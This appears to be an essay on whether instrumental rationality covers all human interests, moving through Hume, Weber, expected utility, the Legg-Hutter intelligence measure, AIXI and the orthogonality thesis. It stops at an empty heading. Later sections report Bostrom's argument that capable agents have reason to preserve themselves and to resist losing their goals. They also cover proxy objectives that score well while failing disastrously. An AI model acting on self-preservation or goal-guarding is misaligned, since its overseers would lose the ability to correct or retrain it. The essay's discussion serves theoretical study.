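# Does instrumental rationality cover all human interests, and what is lost when it alone is maximised?

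## Instrumental rationality, ends and interests

Instrumental rationality is skill at choosing means that serve one's ends, whatever those ends are. In the encyclopedia entry *Instrumental Rationality*, Way gives the example of a smoker who decides to quit, for whom it makes sense to stop buying cigarettes and no sense to carry on as before. Philosophers have long argued about whether practical reason is anything more than this. The argument also bears on artificial intelligence (AI), because much writing on advanced AI treats intelligence as the same skill, the ability to reach goals of any kind. If that account is right, it matters whether the skill covers everything people care about, and what is lost when a person or a machine maximises it alone.

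A birdwatcher sees a small greenish bird in a willow and wants to know whether it is a chiffchaff or a willow warbler, two species that look almost the same but sound quite different. She keeps no list, nobody is paying her, and no survey will use the record. Finding out which bird it is would not help her get anything else she wants.

Standing still, raising her binoculars, checking the colour of the legs and waiting for a song are her means to telling the two birds apart, which is a final end, something she wants for its own sake. Means and ends can overlap. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Instrumental Rationality* (2013) counts as a means anything that helps to bring an end about, including an act that is part of the end, as playing one measure is part of playing a sonata. Raising the binoculars only causes her to see the legs, but seeing them is already part of telling the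 birds apart.

An interest is something that matters to a person or for her, whether or not she has made it an end. Cognitive interests are interests in perceiving, knowing or understanding. The birdwatcher has made one of hers an end, but people have many others that they never make into ends.

### Hume and Weber on ends

The best-known statement that reason serves ends without setting them comes from the eighteenth-century Scottish philosopher David Hume, in *Of the influencing motives of the will*, a section of his *Treatise of Human Nature*. He argued that reasoning relates ideas to one another, as in mathematics, and discovers causes and effects, but that neither activity moves anyone to act. A merchant adds up his accounts because he wants to pay a debt, and would otherwise not care about the sum. Hume then argued that if reason cannot start an action, it cannot stop one either, since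 only a contrary impulse can hold an impulse back. He concluded that reason is "the slave of the passions".

It follows that a passion can be unreasonable only indirectly, when it rests on a false belief about what exists or when the person chooses means that will not work. Someone who would rather see the world destroyed than have his finger scratched has made neither mistake, and neither has someone who prefers what he admits is less good for him.

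Hume's remark that it can never concern us to know that one thing causes another if we are indifferent to both seems to conflict with the example of the birdwatcher, who has no stake in either species. He answers this seven sections later, in *Of curiosity, or the love of truth*, where he treats the wish to know as a passion in its own right and compares it with hunting. A rich man will spend hours hunting woodcock but take no pleasure in shooting crows. The usefulness of the meat only holds his attention, and his pleasure comes from the exertion, difficulty and uncertainty of the hunt. Once absorbed in the chase, he also comes to care about the catch and is uneasy if he misses it.

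On Hume's account, the birdwatcher mostly wants the exercise of looking. We could test this by having a companion name the bird at once. If she is annoyed, Hume's description fits her. If she is content, she wanted the fact, and her curiosity is closer to the other kind he described, in people who long to know their neighbours' business and depend on others to tell them. He attributed that kind to the discomfort of an unsettled idea. Her wish did not come from reasoning in either case.

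The usual "Humean" view requires people to take the means to their ends but has no further test for the ends themselves. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it is doubtful that Hume held this view, and his own may have been less moderate. If a driver heads for Memphis on a road that does not go there, Hume faults the driver's belief about the road, not the intention. Many scholars conclude that he thought actions and intentions could be neither rational nor irrational. A case from the philosopher John Broome is a problem for that position. A man in a burning hotel intends to live and knows that the window is the only way out, but he sits on the sill singing until the flames reach him. He is plainly irrational, although he has no false beliefs.

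That requirement applies when a person intends an end, but not when she merely wants it. Way points out that a person who wants to finish a paper tonight and also wants to see a film on its last showing must leave one desire unsatisfied, and there is nothing irrational in that. The birdwatcher makes no error if she would merely like to know and goes home to dinner, but she does make one if she has resolved to find out and leaves her binoculars in the bag.

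She can repair the error either by getting the binoculars out or by ceasing to care which bird it is. One influential formulation, the wide-scope principle, forbids only the combination of intending an end, believing some means necessary and not taking it. By that principle alone, the two repairs are equally good. Its defenders want this result, because otherwise a student who intends to pass an exam and believes that only cheating will do it would be obliged to cheat. Critics find it hard to accept that the repairs are on a par. But if the principle is roughly right, instrumental rationality gives people no reason to keep an end they could drop.

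In *Economy and Society*, the German sociologist Max Weber called an action instrumentally rational when a person uses her expectations about things and other people as means to ends she has thought through. He called it value-rational when she acts from a conscious belief in the worth of the act itself, whatever its prospects of success. A witness who tells the truth in a trial whose verdict is already fixed would be acting value-rationally. In *The Theory of Social and Economic Organization* (1947), an English translation of part of the same work, Weber also thought that an observer can understand someone's choice of means with great certainty but must sometimes accept that person's ultimate values as given data. This point is about what sociologists can understand, while Hume's was about what reason can do, but in both cases the ends come from somewhere else.

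The birdwatcher fits neither of Weber's types neatly. She wants the identification for its own sake, as a value-rational person would, but she also cares very much whether she gets the bird right, and will try another method if one fails. Value-rational action disregards consequences, as Jon Elster puts it in a chapter of Turner's *The Cambridge Companion to Weber* (2000). Having a final end is therefore different from acting value-rationally, and most instrumental reasoning serves final ends. Instrumental reasoning need not be selfish, either. Elster thinks Weber came close to equating instrumental rationality with self-interest, and gives the counterexample of a donor who chooses among charities by asking where the money will do most good.

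### The expected-utility rule

Economists and computer scientists give this picture a mathematical form. A utility function assigns each outcome a number, so that higher numbers mark outcomes the agent prefers. To evaluate an option, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

EU(a) = Σ p(o | a) × u(o)

In this formula, *a* is an option, *o* is one of its possible outcomes, *p(o | a)* is the probability of that outcome given the option, and *u(o)* is the outcome's utility. Under this rule, the agent should choose the option with the highest total.

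Suppose the birdwatcher can either wait for the bird to sing or walk closer to see its legs. Naming the bird is worth 10 to her, a pleasant look at a bird she cannot name is worth 2, and having it fly off before she can name it is worth 0. If she waits, there is a 50% chance that it sings. If she walks closer, there is a 70% chance that she sees its legs and a 30% chance that it flies off before she can name it.

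Wait: (0.5 × 10) + (0.5 × 2) = 6

Walk closer: (0.7 × 10) + (0.3 × 0) = 7

She should walk closer. If she were less curious, so that naming the bird was worth only 4, waiting would score 3 and walking closer 2.8, so she should stay where she is. If naming the bird added nothing to the pleasure of looking at it, waiting would score 2 and walking closer 1.4, and she would have no reason to do anything except enjoy the view. The same rule produces all three answers, but it doesn't rank the three versions of her or measure what the last has lost compared with the first.

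*(Ir)rationality in AI* (Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi, 2023), a survey of how different fields use the word "rational", reports that AI and economics both count failing to maximise expected utility as irrational. It adds that agents cannot maximise perfectly in most environments. The economist Herbert Simon proposed that people instead take the first option that meets some standard they have set. This changes how much an agent searches, but the standard, like the utilities, still has to come from outside the decision procedure.

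### Interests and preferences

A utility function records a person's preferences, which can differ from her interests. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, uses this distinction to decide what an AI system acting for someone should aim at. The system might follow her instructions, what she means by them, the preferences her behaviour reveals, or the preferences she would have if she were informed and instrumentally rational. It might instead do what is in her interest, meaning what is objectively good for her. Gabriel's last candidate is moral values, which also take into account the claims of other people and perhaps of nature.

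Revealed preferences are attractive because an observer can collect them, but many different reward functions fit the same behaviour. Someone who filmed the birdwatcher all morning could not be sure whether she wanted to know the species, to get out of the house or to practise with new binoculars. A more serious problem is that people choose things that harm them, through ignorance, addiction or heavy discounting of the future, and occasionally on purpose. Preferences also adapt to circumstances, so people who have learned to expect less may ask for less. Gabriel cites the economist Amartya Sen's observation that a person with few opportunities and little hope may reconcile herself to deprivation more easily than someone raised in comfort.

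Correcting her information and reasoning removes only some of these errors. As Gabriel notes, with Hume in mind, a person can be fully informed and perfectly instrumentally rational while pursuing any end, including harm to herself. She could devote her life to counting blades of grass while her friendships and health deteriorate. Some philosophers, including Kant and Derek Parfit, reply that rationality also requires choosing ends worth having, but there is little agreement on which ends those are.

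Gabriel avoids part of that dispute by basing interests on what makes a life go well. He says the most widespread accounts include goods such as health, shelter, education, autonomy and social relationships. A person can have such an interest without wanting anyone to serve it. If the birdwatcher's sight is failing and she refuses an eye test because she dreads the result, the test is in her interest even though she prefers not to have it. She can also have an interest she has never thought about. If she is slowly losing the highest notes of birdsong and has not noticed, she has an interest in her hearing although she has formed no goal about it. Hume recognised at least the first kind of gap, between interest and preference, since he remarked that people often knowingly act against their interest.

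Some philosophers doubt that the gap is wide because they hold that well-being consists in the satisfaction of desires. They would say that bad eyesight harms the birdwatcher because it frustrates her other desires, such as the desire to see birds. This explains the eye test case well enough, but it is harder to explain what harms someone whose desires have shrunk to fit her circumstances, since she may have no frustrated desires.

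### Three separate claims

These distinctions make it possible to separate three claims about instrumental rationality that are easy to run together:

- The reduction claim: intelligence is nothing more than instrumental rationality.
- The coverage claim: one can state every human interest as an end for instrumental reasoning to serve.
- The displacement claim: maximising instrumental rationality alone pushes out other interests, cognitive ones among them.

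The reduction claim is about what intelligence is, and researchers disagree about it. Macmillan-Scott and Musolesi cite computer scientists who define machine intelligence as a form of rationality, and psychologists who keep the two apart and regard rationality as the broader notion. Neither position determines whether a list of ends can cover every human interest. Even if intelligence is only skill with means, the witness's reason for telling the truth might be that doing so honours something of value, without helping to bring about any valued state of affairs. If no list of ends could capture that reason, coverage would fail, and intelligence so defined would not cover everything people care about. Coverage could also hold if the reduction claim is false. Suppose picking out a bird among leaves is part of intelligence whether or not any goal calls for it. One could still write "tell the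 birds apart" on a list of ends, and do the same for every other interest.

Displacement can also happen when the coverage claim is true. Suppose the birdwatcher joins a website that ranks its members by the number of species they record in a day, and she sets out to climb the ranking. A doubtful warbler takes twenty minutes to identify and adds one species at most, while the same twenty minutes at a reservoir might add five, so she stops looking hard at warblers. Her wish to know was easy to state as an end, and earlier it had a utility of 10, but the end she now maximises, her place in the ranking, leaves it out. Gabriel makes a similar point about machines. It is hard to specify an objective that captures everything people care about, so in practice an artificial agent will probably optimise a stand-in, and the outcome that scores best on a nearly correct stand-in could be disastrous by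 the true objective.

If she had maximised a function that gave her curiosity its proper weight, she might still have left some warblers unnamed to get home for dinner. That would be a trade between two things she had counted, not displacement. Failing to cover an interest also doesn't guarantee that anything is lost. A man who walks in the same wood every morning purely for his health may have an attachment to the place that can't be expressed in any list of ends, and the walks may sustain it by accident.

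Displacement could also happen without a faulty measure. If abandoning an end satisfies the demands of instrumental rationality as well as pursuing it does, an agent who cared only about meeting those demands could do so by wanting very little, and a wish to tell two warblers apart would be among the easiest things to give up. Someone who accepts the reduction claim can draw on Hume to deny that people are like this. On Hume's view, the passions provide our ends, curiosity is one of the passions, and skill with means cannot remove it.

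## How intelligence came to be defined as the pursuit of given goals

An artificial agent has no passions to supply its ends, so its designers supply them. *Artificial Intelligence: A Modern Approach*, a standard textbook by Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig first published in 1995, organises the whole subject around this arrangement. It defines an agent as anything that perceives its surroundings through sensors and acts on them. A rational agent chooses the action it can expect to score best on a performance measure, given what it has perceived so far and any knowledge its designers built in.

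Russell and Norvig tell designers to specify the performance measure, the environment, the means of acting and the sensors before they build anything. For a self-driving taxi, the measure might combine safety, speed, comfort, obedience to traffic law and profit. The taxi's software then has to find a good way through the traffic, but the company decides whether the passengers' comfort should count at all.

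This was an account of the systems that AI researchers should try to build. In *Universal Intelligence*, the computer scientists Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter (2007) claimed more boldly that the ability to reach goals is the essence of intelligence. They started from ten definitions, most of them by psychologists. Together, these describe someone who pursues an objective in an environment and must learn along the way, because nobody can know the whole environment beforehand. Robert Sternberg defined intelligence as skill at achieving whatever you want in life within your own society and culture, which might mean good grades for one person and basketball for another. Legg and Hutter condensed the ten definitions into a single sentence, which defines intelligence as a measure of how well an agent can reach its goals across many different environments.

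Legg and Hutter had picked those ten definitions because they thought them similar, so the agreement among them proves little. The definitions they discussed next are a better test. A statement signed by 52 experts described intelligence as a general capability that includes reasoning, planning, thinking abstractly and understanding complex ideas. Legg and Hutter replied that people need all of these to reach their goals, and that intelligence is the effect of such capacities, whatever they are. A definition from 1921 equated intelligence with the capacity for knowledge and the knowledge a person has. They answered that knowledge counts only if its owner can use it for some purpose, and that information without a use is merely data.

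By that standard, a birdwatcher who works out that a bird is a chiffchaff, and never uses the fact, has acquired data. Legg and Hutter could say that her goal was to name the bird and that she achieved it. She would then get credit for achieving a goal, just as she would for hitting the bird with a stone if that had been her goal.

*On the universal definition of intelligence* (2026) places their definition among the closest the field has to a consensus. It has rivals, such as François Chollet's, which defines intelligence by how efficiently a system learns new skills.

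### The Legg-Hutter measure

Legg and Hutter turned their one-sentence definition into a formula. An agent and an environment take turns. The environment sends an observation and a reward between 0 and 1, and the agent responds with an action. In one of their examples, the agent guesses how many heads will come up when two coins are tossed. It then observes the number of heads and receives a dollar if the guess was right. With fair coins, the best policy is to guess one head every time, which wins half the time. If the coins are biased, a good agent notices after a while and changes its guess.

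The score of an agent across all such environments is:

Υ(π) = Σ 2^(−K(μ)) × V(π, μ)

- *π* is the agent, described only by the actions it takes after any given history of actions, observations and rewards.
- *μ* is an environment. The sum runs over every environment whose probabilities a computer program could calculate.
- *V(π, μ)* is the total reward the agent can expect in that environment. Legg and Hutter admit only environments whose rewards never add up to more than 1, so that no environment can swamp the others and nobody has to choose a rate for discounting later rewards.
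- *K(μ)* is the complexity of the environment, meaning the length in bits of the shortest program that describes it. A string of a trillion zeros has low complexity because a very short program can print it, while a long random string usually has no description much shorter than itself.
- *2^(−K(μ))* is the weight of the environment. Each extra bit of complexity halves it.

The weights express Occam's razor, the principle of preferring the simplest hypothesis that fits the data. Most people continue the series 2, 4, 6, 8 with 10. A fourth-degree polynomial also fits the four numbers and gives 58, but that answer would be wrong on an intelligence test. Because simpler environments get more weight, an agent that favours simple explanations does well on average, though it can still be unlucky. Legg and Hutter imagine a man who offers you twenty ten-dollar notes one at a time. He hands over each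 note you accept, but shoots you if you accept the thirteenth. Accepting it is still the intelligent choice, given what you know.

Suppose there were only two environments, with complexities of 1 and 3, and the more complex one was also harder to do well in. Agent A earns 0.9 in the first and 0.2 in the second. Agent B earns 0.6 and 1.0.

Agent A: (2^−1 × 0.9) + (2^−3 × 0.2) = 0.45 + 0.025 = 0.475

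Agent B: (2^−1 × 0.6) + (2^−3 × 1.0) = 0.3 + 0.125 = 0.425

A ranks higher because the simpler environment counts four times as much, even though A fails in the harder environment and B gets all the reward available there. But complexity and difficulty don't always go together. An environment could be very complex and still give the full reward whatever the agent does, so doing nothing would be as good as any other policy.

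Specialised systems score badly on this scale. Deep Blue, the IBM computer that beat the world chess champion, could only play chess, which is just one environment, with a fairly small weight. Legg and Hutter rank Deep Blue below a crude program that keeps a table of which actions led to reward after which observations and usually repeats the best one.

### What is settled before the reasoning starts

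In the coin game, the agent guesses 0, 1 or 2, then observes the number of heads. Because the environment supplies this count, the agent never has to tell heads from tails or one coin from another. Legg and Hutter could have used a camera instead, with each observation a grid of pixels. The agent would then have to find the coins in the picture, but its score would reflect this only if finding them increased its reward.

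The reward is fixed too. Legg and Hutter considered building a goal into each agent, but that would have limited every agent to one goal. They also considered explaining the goal in words, which works for people but not for dogs and cats. They settled on the method of animal trainers, who reward the behaviour they want and leave the animal to work out what it is. In a narrow sense the agent's goal is always to collect reward, but in a broader sense the goal varies, because any kind of behaviour can be rewarded. The environment, not the agent, determines which behaviour that is.

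They allowed that an agent might be intelligent "in an abstract sense" without any objective to apply its intelligence to. They left it out because such intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. That is a reason for measuring something else, but it doesn't show that intelligence without an objective is impossible, as a defender of the reduction claim would need to.

Legg and Hutter treated reward as coming from the environment. They partly agreed that it might seem more natural to make reward part of the agent, since the pain of a burned hand arises inside the person. But an agent with complete control over its own rewards could give itself the maximum forever, which they compared to taking drugs. They thought a more accurate model would have a separate goal system that interprets the state of the world and rewards the agent accordingly. For simplicity, they made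 that system part of the environment.

Later theorists have loosened this part of the model. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) removes the reward signal and assigns a utility to the whole history of actions and observations. Such an agent could value histories in which it looks at a bird for a long time, even if nothing in the environment rewards it for looking. There may be no best policy unless the utility function is continuous, which means roughly that events far enough in the future make almost no difference to a history's utility. The theory still does not specify which utility function an agent should have.

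### AIXI and the choice of reference machine

AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter introduced in 2000, has the highest possible Legg-Hutter score. It starts with the hypothesis that it could be in any computable environment, and gives simpler environments a higher probability, using the same weights as the formula. After each observation, it raises the probability of the hypotheses that predicted it and lowers the rest. Before each action, it considers every possible course of future events under every remaining hypothesis and chooses the action with the greatest expected total reward.

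This is the expected-utility rule under which the birdwatcher should walk closer to the warbler, except that AIXI doesn't need to be given the probabilities. Someone had to tell her that she had a 70% chance of seeing the bird's legs, whereas AIXI calculates its own probabilities from its experience and its preference for simplicity, though someone must still tell it how much a named bird is worth.

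Nobody could build AIXI, because no program can calculate the complexity of every environment, but it serves as an upper limit. *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report whose authors include Legg and Hutter, places it at the far end of a scale that runs from human-level AI through superintelligence. Increasingly powerful systems could approach it but never reach it.

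Legg and Hutter themselves pointed out a weakness in the scale. The length of the shortest program depends on the computer that runs it, and their formula assumes a particular idealised computer, the reference machine. Suppose a different machine could describe the harder environment in the example with a program of 2 bits instead of 3. Agent A would then score 0.5 and agent B 0.55, so B would now rank higher although neither agent had changed. Legg and Hutter expected the effect to be minor for highly intelligent agents, provided the reference machine was simple.

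*Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) proves that the choice of reference machine can have an arbitrarily large effect. It constructs a reference machine that assigns a very high probability to a threatening environment. This environment behaves normally while the agent follows some fixed policy, such as doing nothing, but gives no reward ever again once the agent departs from it. An AIXI agent using this machine will follow the policy unless it expects almost no reward from doing so. It never learns that the threat is empty, because while it follows the policy it sees what it would see if there were no threat.

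With a suitably chosen machine, doing nothing scores almost as high as any policy can. AIXI can score near the bottom of an ordinary scale if its own machine favours a bad enough policy. Leike and Hutter concluded that Legg-Hutter intelligence is "entirely subjective" and that AIXI is the most intelligent agent only relative to a choice of machine. They attributed this to a lack of exploration. AIXI seeks reward early, before it has learned much, so it relies on its initial probabilities and may never correct them if they are wrong. Adding a separate exploration component helps, but the version they discuss has to try actions that it already expects to be extremely damaging or dangerous.

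Nobody has found a principled way to exclude machines like Leike and Hutter's, although the two described their machines as unnatural and an admirer of the measure could reasonably ask why contrived cases should matter. One attempt tried to identify the most natural machines by how briefly each can simulate the others, but the calculation has no solution. Another idea is to require a short translation between any acceptable machine and a trusted one, but someone would have to choose the trusted machine, and the length limit would have to be strict. By Leike and Hutter's bounds, ten extra bits are enough to run the ordinary machine on one that makes AIXI obey whenever it expects more than a thousandth of the maximum reward.

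None of this undermines Legg and Hutter's initial definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in many environments. People can accept that definition and still disagree about how much each environment should count. But a single ranking requires weights for the environments, and those weights can't be derived from skill at reaching goals.

### Bostrom's definition and the orthogonality thesis

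In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) asked what very capable machines would do, and in particular whether they would come to want what people want. He used "intelligence" to mean something like instrumental rationality, which he described as "skill at prediction, planning, and means-ends reasoning in general".

Using "intelligence" in this sense, Bostrom stated the orthogonality thesis, which holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. A superintelligent machine's only final goal might be to count the grains of sand on the island of Boracay, or to calculate digits of pi for ever. Bostrom thought such a machine would be easier to build than one with human values. He allowed a few exceptions. A very simple system might be unable to hold complicated goals, and an intelligent agent that could alter itself and urgently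 wished to be stupid might not stay intelligent for long.

Bostrom's case for the narrow definition relies on an example from Derek Parfit. A man cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to anything that happens to him on a future Tuesday. He would choose agony next Tuesday over a mild ache next Wednesday. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom took no position on that, because the man could still be excellent at predicting, planning and getting what he wants, which would make him highly intelligent in Bostrom's sense.

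Bostrom treated morality the same way. Suppose there are objective moral facts, and that anyone who fully understands them will want to act on them. If intelligence included that understanding, a supremely intelligent being could not devote itself to counting sand while people starved, and the thesis would be false. Bostrom avoided this result by placing such understanding outside intelligence, although some philosophers think intelligence includes the ability to judge one's own ends.

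The thesis resembles Hume's view that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act, but Bostrom did not base it on that view. Even if some beliefs could motivate by themselves, an agent might have a standing desire strong enough to override them, or might be very intelligent without ever forming those beliefs.

He offered his definition "for our purposes", and added that a superintelligent agent might not be fully instrumentally rational in every domain. So someone can accept everything he says about sand-counting machines and still reject the reduction claim. Legg and Hutter come much closer to asserting that claim.

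In *General Purpose Intelligence*, Bostrom's colleague Stuart Armstrong thought that the word "intelligence" had too many connotations and that "efficiency" would be better. He kept the old word only because everyone used it. The thesis sounds much less surprising with his suggested word, because few people would expect efficiency to bring wisdom or doubt that a highly efficient agent could pursue almost any goal.

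Legg and Hutter deliberately left resources out of their definition of intelligence. They argued that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a human, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than a human just because its brain was smaller. Armstrong, by contrast, had in mind the ability to solve problems with limited knowledge and resources. Under both definitions, an agent's intelligence still depends on whether it achieves its goals.

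Armstrong also saw that the thesis can be trivially true. If an agent consists of a planner and a separate utility function, a programmer can replace the function and leave the planner alone. AIXI works like this and will maximise whatever reward signal someone connects to it. But nobody could build AIXI, so he offered another argument for agents that could physically exist. Anyone who denies the thesis must believe that at least one goal is impossible for any efficient agent in the real world to have. It would follow that a rich and determined human society could not pursue that goal effectively even if it tried for a very long time, which seems hard to believe. He thought the thesis false if taken literally, so he excluded goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence and goals too complicated for the agent to use.

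### The case for the definition

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who argue that superhuman AI would probably kill everyone, think the danger does not depend on a definition of intelligence. In *Is intelligence a meaningful concept?*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they point out that humans have won 77 Nobel Prizes in Chemistry in thirty years and chimpanzees have won none. They use "intelligence" as a label for whatever in human brains explains this difference. The label can be useful before anyone understands what it refers to, just as fire was useful to people long before they knew any chemistry. For machines, they apply the label to the ability to predict and steer the world, not to any particular internal process.

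Researchers can at least try to measure a capability of this kind. Legg and Hutter's score puts every agent on a single scale, although no one can calculate it exactly. They compared the score to the mathematical definition of a random sequence. No test can check a sequence for every possible pattern, so statisticians check for many and accept that they may miss one. Similarly, a researcher could generate environments at random, run an agent in each and combine its scores. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure*, Legg and Veness (2011) set out to make the idea workable and acknowledged that the original measure cannot evaluate real agents directly.

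The definition can also apply equally to a dog, a person or a program, because it doesn't require language, hands or eyes. The Turing test, which a machine passes if human judges cannot tell it from a person, puts machines at a disadvantage for reasons that have little to do with intelligence. To pass, a program might have to make typing errors and pretend to be slow at arithmetic.

A neutral measure of intelligence may not score people much higher than some learning algorithms. Legg and Hutter raised this possibility after observing that much of the human brain is devoted to processing information from the human senses, which makes it rather specialised. The ability to pick out a small bird among moving leaves would add very little to a person's score, because most computable environments contain no leaves or birds. Genewein and colleagues say that anyone who finds the full range of environments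 too broad could restrict it to tasks of "current and future human interest". A strict restriction would invalidate many of the proofs that AIXI is optimal, and it would require someone to say what the human interests are.

Legg and Hutter answered the philosopher John Searle in a similar way. Searle had argued that a machine might appear intelligent without understanding anything. They replied that if understanding improves an agent's performance in some environment, the score already includes it. If it makes no difference to performance anywhere, it has no bearing on their aim of building powerful and flexible machines. That is a fair answer for an engineer, but it would not satisfy someone who wants to understand a proof and not just recite it perfectly.

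For Bostrom, the main advantage of the narrow definition was that it helps to predict behaviour. To predict what a powerful machine will do, we need to know its goals and how good it is at finding means to achieve them. Whether those goals are wise or worthwhile is a separate matter, and a machine with foolish goals could still have enormous effects. Even without knowing a machine's goals, we can predict some of its behaviour, because certain means serve almost any goal. Most agents, for example, have a reason to preserve themselves, because an agent that is still running next year can do more to achieve its goal than one that isn't.

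Bostrom's agents also have a reason to preserve their goals. The wide-scope principle alone equally allows an agent to pursue an end or drop it. Bostrom's agent, however, judges that choice by its current goals, which are usually less likely to be achieved if it abandons them. A machine whose goal is to count sand will therefore resist losing that goal. But Bostrom noted that an agent would have an instrumental reason to delete any part of its utility function that takes a lot of storage and hardly ever affects a decision.

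## Whether every human interest can be written as a goal to maximise

The coverage claim is that every human interest can be included in a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome. The best argument for it comes from a theorem that the mathematician John von Neumann and the economist Oskar Morgenstern published in 1944. They proved that if a person's preferences meet four conditions, a single utility function fits them all, even if she cares about things that seem to have no common unit, such as friendship, paintings and birds. Each of her interests can then raise the number assigned to an outcome.

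The conditions, known as axioms, concern preferences between gambles. A gamble gives each of several outcomes some probability, and getting one outcome for certain counts as a gamble too. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022) gives the axioms in symbols. In words, they are roughly:

- Completeness: given any two gambles, she prefers one of them or is indifferent between them.
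- Transitivity: if she likes A at least as much as B, and B at least as much as C, she likes A at least as much as C.
- Continuity: if she ranks B between A and C, there is some probability at which she is indifferent between having B for certain and a gamble between A and C.
- Independence: if she prefers A to B, she also prefers a chance of A to an equal chance of B, as long as the rest of the gamble is the same.

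Continuity lets us express preferences as numbers. Suppose the birdwatcher's best Saturday is lunch with an old friend, which we give a utility of 1, and her worst is a day on her tax return, which we give 0. She ranks an exhibition of paintings between them. We offer her a choice between the exhibition for certain and a gamble that leads to either the lunch or the tax return. If she is indifferent when the lunch has a probability of 70%, the exhibition has a utility of 0.7. If a morning with a difficult warbler has a utility of 0.6 by the same method, she will prefer it to an even chance of the lunch or the tax return, which has a utility of 0.5.

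Multiplying all the numbers by ten and adding fifty would give a new function that fits her preferences equally well, just as Celsius and Fahrenheit both measure temperature. So the numbers don't mean that the exhibition is 70% as good as the lunch.

*Normative Theories of Rational Choice*, an older Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry on expected utility, describes John Broome's view that utility measures how good outcomes are rather than how much someone prefers them. This view helps the claim that every interest can be written as a goal to maximise, because it can include interests that nobody has turned into a preference. If the birdwatcher is losing the highest notes of birdsong without noticing, no function built from her preferences will include the loss, but one that ranks outcomes by how good they are for her could.

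The theorem does not prove that rational people must satisfy the axioms, or that someone who satisfies them has a utility function in her head. The philosopher Lyle Zynda and others have pointed out that the same preferences also fit a different model, in which she fails to maximise expected utility and her degrees of belief break the laws of probability. Many economists regard utility as only a convenient way of describing preferences. If they are right, the exhibition's utility of 0.7 describes what the birdwatcher would choose but doesn't explain why she would choose it.

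### Torn between two careers

Jane is an electrician who has never given much thought to becoming a singer or an astronaut. She doesn't prefer either career to the other, but she isn't indifferent between them. If she were, an extra $100 for being a singer would make her prefer that career, since she would rather have the money than not, but she still has no preference when the $100 is added. Her preferences violate the completeness axiom, and it is hard to see what mistake she has made. The same problem arises with weightier interests, as in Jean-Paul Sartre's example of a young man who must choose between staying with his ailing mother and joining the Free French.

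One reply is that Jane could fill the gap without giving up any of her existing preferences. For example, she might decide that she would need an extra $5,000 a year to choose singing, and a utility function would then fit her preferences. But she could fill the gap in many other ways, and her existing preferences don't determine which is right.

The economist Robert Aumann showed in 1962 how to use a set of utility functions instead of a single one. The set contains every utility function that agrees with the preferences Jane does have. She prefers one option to another only when every function ranks the first higher. When the functions disagree, she needs a rule for choosing. A strict rule allows only options that at least one function ranks first. Aumann's own rule allows any option unless every function ranks the same alternative above it. Suppose some functions rank singing first, teaching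 second and space flight third, while the rest have the reverse order. The strict rule excludes teaching because no function ranks it first, but Aumann's rule allows it because no alternative ranks above it in every function.

Some philosophers deny that there is a gap. They think one career is better, or the two are exactly equal, and Jane just can't tell. They may be right about which life would go better for her, but their view is much less plausible about her preferences, since she has barely thought about either career and it is unclear what would make a hidden preference hers. Others think that it is vague which option is better, or that nobody can compare the two. Ruth Chang thinks that two options can be "on a par", a fourth relation besides better, worse and equal.

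Each committee member's function can still include every interest. But Jane no longer has one number to maximise, and on many questions the committee will not determine her choice.

### When everything counts as maximising

In 1953, the economist Maurice Allais published an example that causes trouble for the independence axiom. It involves four lotteries:

- A: $100 million for certain.
- B: a 10% chance of $500 million, an 89% chance of $100 million and a 1% chance of nothing.
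- C: an 11% chance of $100 million and an 89% chance of nothing.
- D: a 10% chance of $500 million and a 90% chance of nothing.

It seems reasonable to prefer A to B, because A is safe, and D to C, because the chances are almost the same and the prize is much bigger. No utility function over sums of money fits both preferences. Once we cancel what A and B have in common, A has the higher expected utility only if

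0.11 × u($100m) > 0.10 × u($500m) + 0.01 × u($0)

and C has a higher expected utility than D under exactly the same condition. Anyone who prefers A to B should therefore prefer C to D.

We can reconcile these preferences with the theory by describing the outcomes more fully. Going home with nothing after turning down a certain fortune is worse than going home with nothing when that was likely all along. If these are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the conflict disappears. But the same method can remove the conflict from any preferences. Suppose a man prefers apples to oranges, oranges to pears and pears to apples. We could say that an apple he chooses over an orange is a different outcome from an apple he turns down for a pear, and he would no longer be breaking any axiom.

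The philosopher Adrian Piper, in *Rationality and the Structure of the Self, Volume I* (2008), thinks this kind of emptiness affects the whole utility-maximising model. She quotes the economist D. M. Winch, who called it a truism that consumers maximise utility, because utility is by definition whatever they try to maximise. Her own example is Reginald, a mole in a local government office whose task is to obstruct its work. He does this very efficiently, by arguing eloquently for useless forms and flooding his staff with them once they are approved. If succeeding in whatever one intends counts as maximising, then Reginald and his most diligent colleague are both maximisers, and "maximising" means little more than acting on purpose.

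Defenders can make the model more demanding by requiring people to serve a coherent set of ranked ends. A gambling addict who spends everything on the lottery, and so can't afford to pursue his other ends, would seem to fail this test. But a defender might say that winning must have mattered more to him than everything else, since he acted as if it did. Piper objects that this lets people rearrange their priorities after the fact to suit whatever they have done, so that no action could ever fail. Inferring preferences from behaviour has the same problem, Piper argues, because if performing an action shows that it had the highest expected utility, even inconsistent behaviour will count as maximising.

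This emptiness matters when we ask what people lose. By the test Piper criticises, the birdwatcher who stopped looking hard at warblers to climb a website's ranking proved by her behaviour that she preferred the ranking. She therefore maximised her utility both before and after the change. Under the theory, she cannot have lost anything by it, because the theory doesn't allow for mistaken choices.

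Broome answers this by limiting redescription. Someone may rank two outcomes differently only if they differ in a way that justifies preferring one to the other. The disappointment of losing a guaranteed fortune probably justifies a preference, but the mere fact that a pear was on offer probably doesn't, so the man with the fruit is irrational after all. The theory can then rule out some preferences again, but someone has to judge which differences justify a preference, and a follower of Hume can't easily leave that judgement to reason.

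### Limits on what one may do

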